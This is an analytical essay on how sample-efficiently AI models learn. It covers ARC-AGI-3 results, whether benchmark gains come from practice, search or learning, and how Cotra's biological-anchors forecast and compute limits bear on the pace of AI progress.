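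Astra needed less experience than people but cost roughly 20 times as much. Its 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. People received about $13 per game attempted and another $5 if they finished it.

### Learning, practice or search?

These results could mean that large-scale training has finally produced an efficient learner, but if so, scale alone was not enough. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper notes that base models, which have had only the main training run, still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Most of the progress came after developers taught models to reason at length before answering.

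Scale isn't always necessary either. ARC Prize gave its top paper award for 2025 to *Less is More*, in which a network with only 7 million parameters scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Faisal mentions a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, that scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard. But these networks specialize in puzzles, so their scores don't show that a small model could learn a wide range of tasks quickly.

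Practice on similar puzzles is a more serious worry. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on the successes, millions of times. The foundation believes that leading models have had something like this preparation for the first two versions, whether or not their developers intended it. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used ARC's codes for green (3) and magenta (6), although the prompt hadn't mentioned the codes or named the test. The model had evidently seen ARC material, but this doesn't show how much the material helped.

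Such practice makes a score less impressive by Chollet's formula, because it adds experience and makes the test less new. The foundation tried to prevent this in ARC-AGI-3 by making the private games very different from the public ones. Developers could still have built large collections of similar games after the launch in March, and the jump from 0.5% to 62.7% in six months is consistent with that. Targeted preparation can clearly work. Tufa Labs won the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, and ARC Prize (2026) describes the lab's earlier entry as a small open model that treats each game as a programming problem.

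Tools built for specific games don't always help with others. With a harness that researchers had designed around a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

Search is another possible explanation, but it only explains how Astra saves actions once it has found a game's rules, not how it finds them from so few moves. The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the tasks by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations. Astra can also search, but it has to learn how the game works first. It writes compact notes on where the objects are, what each control does and which moves should follow. When the foundation let it run code, it built a maze solver for one game, added rules for combat and moving guards, and wrote a program to check its predictions against the game. This is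 like planning inside a learned world model, where Astra can test moves without using real ones. If the rules in the notes were wrong, more search would still produce bad plans.

Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls this ability impressive but says that nobody yet knows how robust it is. Similar action counts also don't show that a model has learned what a person learns. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) warns that even similar sequences of moves can come from different ideas about how a game works.

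Part of the human advantage on ARC may be visual. A person sees a picture, while a language model usually gets rows of numbers and has to work out that some of them form a square. *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025) treated the puzzles as images and reached 60.4% on ARC-AGI-1 with a vision network trained from scratch. A reader who joined the discussion with Byrnes concluded that even abstract tests of sample efficiency reward human assumptions. That is a good reason not to treat ARC as a pure measure of learning ability. The visual advantage explains less about ARC-AGI-3, because the 97.1% result shows a model can read at least some of the games well enough to win.

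Astra's result is good evidence that a trained model can learn the rules of a small, unfamiliar game from fewer moves than most people need. No one outside OpenAI knows how much of that ability comes from practice on similar games. ARC Prize doesn't claim that Astra has human-level general intelligence, and notes that its games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much of the real world.

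*OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) describes a test in which Artificial Analysis had nine language models write code to control a simulated humanoid robot. Each model got five practice runs per task and could save instructions for itself before being tested with new room layouts and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, completing 61 of its 100 attempts, including every attempt at playing a toy piano. GPT-6 Astra, which had been nearly perfect on ARC-AGI-3, averaged 46.1 points out of 100. None of the nine models got any laundry into the washing machine, and together they put only five dishes in the rack in 90 attempts.

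Grasping was the main difficulty, so poor control of the hands may explain more of these failures than slow learning does. In a separate experiment with real robot arms, better control software raised Astra's success at standing three bottles upright from five of ten attempts to all ten, without any change to the model.

### Learning that lasts

What a model learns in context is lost when the session ends, because its parameters haven't changed. A new employee who takes a week to learn an office's procedures still knows them a month later and can build on them, but a language model would have to relearn them in each session unless someone had kept a record. A model could therefore learn very quickly within each session without ever becoming more experienced.

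A model's parameters can still be changed after release. Test-time training, which raised the best competition score on ARC-AGI-1 to 53.5% in 2024, briefly trains a model on the few examples in a task before it answers. These changes only have to help with one puzzle. Keeping them is harder, because adjusting parameters to fit new examples can damage skills that depend on the same parameters, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. A company with millions of customers would also have to store separate changes for each one, or merge what the model learned from all of them without mixing up their private information.

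For now, the usual substitute is to save notes that the model can read next time, as in the robot test. Notes work well for anything easy to write down, such as which button opens a door. They work less well for skills like grasping, which people mostly improve through practice and find hard to put into words. Notes also take up room in the input, and the model has to find the right ones.

Byrnes counts lasting learning among the differences between brains and language models. The writer whose essay he was discussing is more optimistic about today's methods, but agrees that some ideas are still missing, especially for world models that keep learning as they are used. Another participant thought the ingredients probably exist already, but no language model in practical use has them. He expected AI without this ability to remain slow at learning deep skills, even if it became very capable in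 other ways.

The ARC tests can't show whether a system's learning lasts, because they measure how well it does when it first meets a task. A test of lasting learning would give a model hundreds of related games over several weeks and check whether it needed fewer actions on the last games than on the first, without losing its other skills.

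## What do the rival views predict about the pace of AI progress?

Leading models can now learn a small, unfamiliar game in about as few moves as people do, but only after very expensive training. If more compute can produce the rest of human learning ability in the same way, forecasters can estimate how much is needed and when someone could afford it. If it can't, progress depends on a discovery, and it is much harder to predict when that will happen.

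### Cotra's biological anchors

The best-known forecast based on compute is *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) by Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funding organisation Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated when a developer could afford to train a "transformative" model, one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much compute the training would take with 2020 methods, then estimated how quickly better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets would make it affordable.

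For a model about as powerful as a brain, she used this formula:

training compute = F × H × 1,700 × P^0.8

F is the compute the model uses per "subjective second", the time it takes to handle as much information as a person does in one second. P is the number of parameters, and training them takes 1,700 × P^0.8 data points. H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. When a model is predicting the next word, this is clear at once. For a model meant to learn a new profession, finding out might take months of simulated practice, and every data point would then require computing those months of practice.

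Sample efficiency affects the forecast through H. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person. She doubted that researchers could write such a learning algorithm by hand, because the standard training procedure had not become dramatically more sample-efficient in decades. She thought developers would probably have to train a model to be a good learner, as evolution did with animals, and each round of evolutionary selection took a whole lifetime.

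Cotra considered several ways of using biology to estimate the compute required. Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, a summary of her report, lists the weight she gave to each:

| Basis of the estimate | Compute needed with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Computing done by one brain up to age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Brain-like model, short horizon (seconds to minutes) | 10³¹ FLOP | 15% |
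| Brain-like model, medium horizon (minutes to days) | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Brain-like model, long horizon (up to 32 years) | 10³⁸ FLOP | 20% |
| As many parameters as the genome has bytes, long horizon | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| All the computing done by nervous systems during evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount of computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. These assumptions gave an 8% chance of a transformative model by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052.

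### Changing the horizon

Cotra's central values were 10¹⁶ FLOP for F and 3 × 10¹⁴ for P, so the model would need 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁴, data points. If each data point took one subjective second, training would need 6.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP. A longer horizon would increase that figure proportionally.

The table shows how long it would take to get there from GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020 at two rates of growth in effective compute. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander gives 3.6-fold a year as the rate Cotra expected and 10.7-fold as the actual rate since.

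| Effective horizon | Compute needed | Years at 3.6-fold | Years at 10.7-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 seconds | 2 × 10³² FLOP | 16 | 9 |
| 8.8 hours | 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP | 21 | 11 |
| 1 year | 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP | 27 | 14 |

These dates are earlier than Cotra's median mainly because the example assumes a constant growth rate, while she expected growth to slow. She also used ranges instead of single values and got somewhat lower compute requirements.

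Making the horizon a million times longer delays the result by 11 years at the slower growth rate and by 6 at the faster one. The growth rate matters even more for longer horizons. But the horizon would become very important if growth slowed sharply. If effective compute grew by only 50% a year, the same change would add 34 years.

Nobody knows the right horizon, and small changes in the mix of training tasks can alter it enormously. In one of Cotra's examples, tasks range in length from one second to 32 years. A developer uses a fixed share of the training data for the shortest tasks, the same share of the remaining data for the next shortest, and so on. The effective horizon is 15 minutes if that share is 80% and 4.4 years if it is 20%.

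### Yudkowsky's objection and the record so far

The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). It opens with an imagined conversation with Hans Moravec, who in 1988 had used comparisons with the brain to project human-level AI for about 2010. In Yudkowsky's view, the amount of compute a brain uses is little help in predicting when people will build AI, because the compute needed depends on the method. He expected new methods that wouldn't look like steady algorithmic progress. If existing methods were going to take until the 2050s, he thought people would find a new one sooner.

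Alexander gives both Cotra and Yudkowsky some credit. Cotra was right that compute would drive progress and roughly right about spending and chip prices. Her largest error was to assume that algorithms would improve by about 30% a year, whereas Alexander uses a figure of 200%. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this estimate than on any other main part of the model. No new method of the kind Yudkowsky expected has appeared, but Alexander thinks he was right to expect human-level AI before 2050.

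That last judgment is premature, since human-level AI hasn't arrived. In 2022 Cotra moved her own median to 2040. In 2025 John Crox put measured growth rates into Tom Davidson's extended version of her model, and its estimate moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander notes that this matches current expectations, but agreement between two forecasts doesn't confirm either.

The corrected forecast also depends on the rate of software progress, which is very uncertain. If software improved threefold a year from 2020 to 2025, Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP were equivalent to about 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods. That exceeds Cotra's estimate based on one brain's lifetime, so the lack of a transformative model is evidence against that estimate. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from that level, it would pass her short-horizon estimate in about 2027 and her medium-horizon estimate in about 2030 or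 2031. If software improved tenfold a year instead, Grok 4's effective compute already exceeded the short-horizon estimate in 2025.

Alexander also argues that a horizon of seconds must be too short for human-level AI, because models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours. But the length of a task isn't the same as the horizon in Cotra's formula. OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 learned to win 20-minute games with a horizon of about two minutes, because its fast tactics made up for mediocre strategy. Models trained on short tasks may also do well on longer ones, which would reduce the compute required.

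### Do developers need a new learning method?

The optimistic case for present methods doesn't require machines to learn as efficiently as people. Suppose it costs $100 million to teach a model a skill. If customers use the skill a billion times, the training cost is 10 cents per use, which is cheap for most office work. If only a thousand customers need it, each would have to pay $100,000, and hiring a person would usually make more sense. The optimistic forecast depends on how much valuable work consists of common tasks that developers can train for in advance.

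Dwarkesh Patel accepts the argument for common tasks. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he takes the companies' growing revenue as evidence that this approach is very valuable. But he thinks many jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems far from anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it was when he wrote, largely because AI makes them more productive.

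Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks developers need new ideas. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, and said the field was returning to research, this time with very large computers. He didn't think another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, because models generalise much worse than people. He still expected a system that could learn like a person within 5 to 20 years. Yann LeCun, who wants systems to learn world models from video, said in his 2024 interview with Lex Fridman that getting all the parts of such a system to work together would take at least a decade.

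Progress could be fast even if it requires a new method. Reinforcement learning on checkable problems became a central part of training leading models within about a year. If someone found a better way for models to learn, companies could quickly apply it with the chips they already have.

### Why the same gap leads to opposite forecasts

Steven Byrnes and Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, both think today's methods lack something fundamental. Byrnes takes human learning as evidence that a much better algorithm exists. He guesses that human-level AI will need only one consumer gaming chip, even for training from scratch. Bouchard concludes that human-level AI isn't close, because nobody knows how to supply what is missing. Byrnes has pointed out that these positions are compatible, since an algorithm that needs little computing power can still take a long time to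 find.

Byrnes bases his guess mainly on how much computing he thinks the brain does, and only partly on sample efficiency. Cotra estimated that the brain does about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second, or 10²⁴ FLOP by the age of 32. A chip that did 10¹⁴ FLOP a second would need about 300 years to match that total, so Byrnes's guess holds only if the brain does far less computing than she estimated. But even by her estimate, Grok 4's training took about 500 times as much compute as a brain uses in 32 years. If Byrnes is even roughly right about the algorithm, a shortage of compute won't hold up leading developers once someone finds it, and extrapolating compute growth won't predict when that will happen.

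The essay that Byrnes was discussing instead attributes most of the gap to people's earlier experience, the size of the brain and practice in imagination. Its author expects machines to close the gap mostly by using more compute for each real example. In this view, training human-level AI would take at least a thousand times more compute than the best consumer chip could provide. The method that needed a tenth of the text and about 40 times the compute fits this expectation. But researchers developed it with today's networks, so it can't rule out a different kind of learner that needs less text and less compute.

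A participant in the same discussion took a position between these views. He expected scaling to produce a limited kind of human-level AI as models grew from about ten trillion parameters to a quadrillion, and thought the hardware for quadrillion-parameter models was three to five years away. But he thought that without a breakthrough in learning, such a system would acquire deep skills slowly and wouldn't quickly lead to AI far beyond human ability.

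### If compute growth slows

Compute for the largest language-model training runs has grown about fivefold a year. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly, by about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If the largest run grows fivefold a year while total capacity grows 2.5-fold, its share of capacity doubles every year. Starting from 5% of the world's capacity, the largest run would need all of it in a little over four years. Developers could delay this by training for longer, but only for a while.

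Money imposes a similar limit. Cotra's cap of 1% of GDP would be about $300 billion for the United States today. If training costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year, as they have recently, the cost of a run would rise from $1 billion to the cap in under five years. Power is another constraint. If chips did 40% more computing per unit of energy each year, fivefold annual growth in compute would still require 3.6 times as much power each year. A 100-megawatt training run would then grow to about 4.6 gigawatts in three years, the output of several large power stations.

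Toby Ord argues that each further improvement takes a multiple of the computing power needed for the last, and he expects progress to slow appreciably from 2027. Developers also can't repeat the early expansion of reinforcement learning, which took little computing power.

A slowdown would matter more if software progress depends on growing compute. The table shows how long it would take to increase effective compute a thousandfold under different assumptions:

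| | Compute growth per year | Software gain per year | Years for a thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates that Alexander uses | 3.6-fold | 3-fold | 2.9 |
| Budgets stop growing, software progress continues | 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 4.6 |
| Budgets stop growing and software progress slows too | 1.5-fold | 1.3-fold | 10 |

The 1.5-fold growth comes from cheaper chips. The 1.3-fold software gain is close to Byrnes's estimate for improvements to the core learning algorithm alone, so the last row is pessimistic unless progress in data and training methods also largely stops.

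### Could automated researchers find better methods?

Many developers hope to automate AI research and have the automated researchers solve the remaining problems, including poor sample efficiency. In the most dramatic version, AI systems improve their own software, become better or more numerous researchers as a result, and then improve the software further.

In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho explains that this depends on the returns to research, r, where doubling all the research done so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. In the simplest case, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If r is 1.2, doubling the research effort makes software 2.3 times as efficient, which allows a larger increase in the next round, and progress accelerates. If r is 0.6, efficiency is multiplied by about 1.5, then 1.3, then 1.2, and the gains keep shrinking.

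Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. They are based on threefold software progress a year, and raising that to Ho's best guess of tenfold would roughly double r if nothing else changed. But some of the savings attributed to research in these estimates may have come from training existing designs with more compute, as happened with Transformers. If compute produced half of the gain on a logarithmic scale, an estimate of 1.2 would fall to 0.6.

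Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Ho cites Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5, as saying that many improvements look good in small models but fail in large ones. Others may help little until models are large. For example, reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time on GPT-2. A million automated researchers with a fixed number of chips could suggest far more experiments than they could run.

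They might still get around this limit by finding methods that work much better at the same scale, or by building better data and training tasks, which may depend less on scale. Ho thinks such methods are probably hard to find, since otherwise people would have found them already, but he gives about a 15% chance to a 100,000-fold software gain in one year. His argument is weaker against Byrnes, because the scaling evidence comes from LSTMs and Transformers, and a method closer to the brain's might need much smaller experiments.

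### What would distinguish the views

Several observations over the next few years would favour one view over another:

- **Capability after compute slows.** If training compute grew less than twofold a year for two years and the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising by about 14 points a year, training compute would look much less important. If progress slowed too, that would support the compute-based view. Outsiders would need reliable compute figures and would have to allow for extra computing when models answer.
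- **Learning from a child's share of words.** A model trained on 50 million words that matched five-year-olds on grammar, everyday knowledge and conversation would show that a far better learning method exists. If it used little compute, that would support Byrnes, while success only with very large amounts would support the author of the essay he discussed.
- **Driving after general experience.** If a system trained on video and simulated movement learned to drive safely from a few hundred hours on the road, prior experience would explain most of the gap in driving. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the system might be too small or have had the wrong experience.
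- **New jobs without new training data.** If companies could put a model into an unfamiliar specialist job and it became competent within weeks, Patel's main objection to present methods would lose much of its force. If developers still needed hundreds of experts for each new skill, his view would look stronger. His bet on software engineers is a weaker test, since demand for them could rise even if AI learned very efficiently.
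- **Automated research on a fixed budget.** If AI researchers repeatedly found large savings that held up in full-sized models without extra training compute or a larger budget for experiments, the compute bottleneck would be weaker than Ho expects. Savings that appeared only in small models, or only as budgets grew, would support him.
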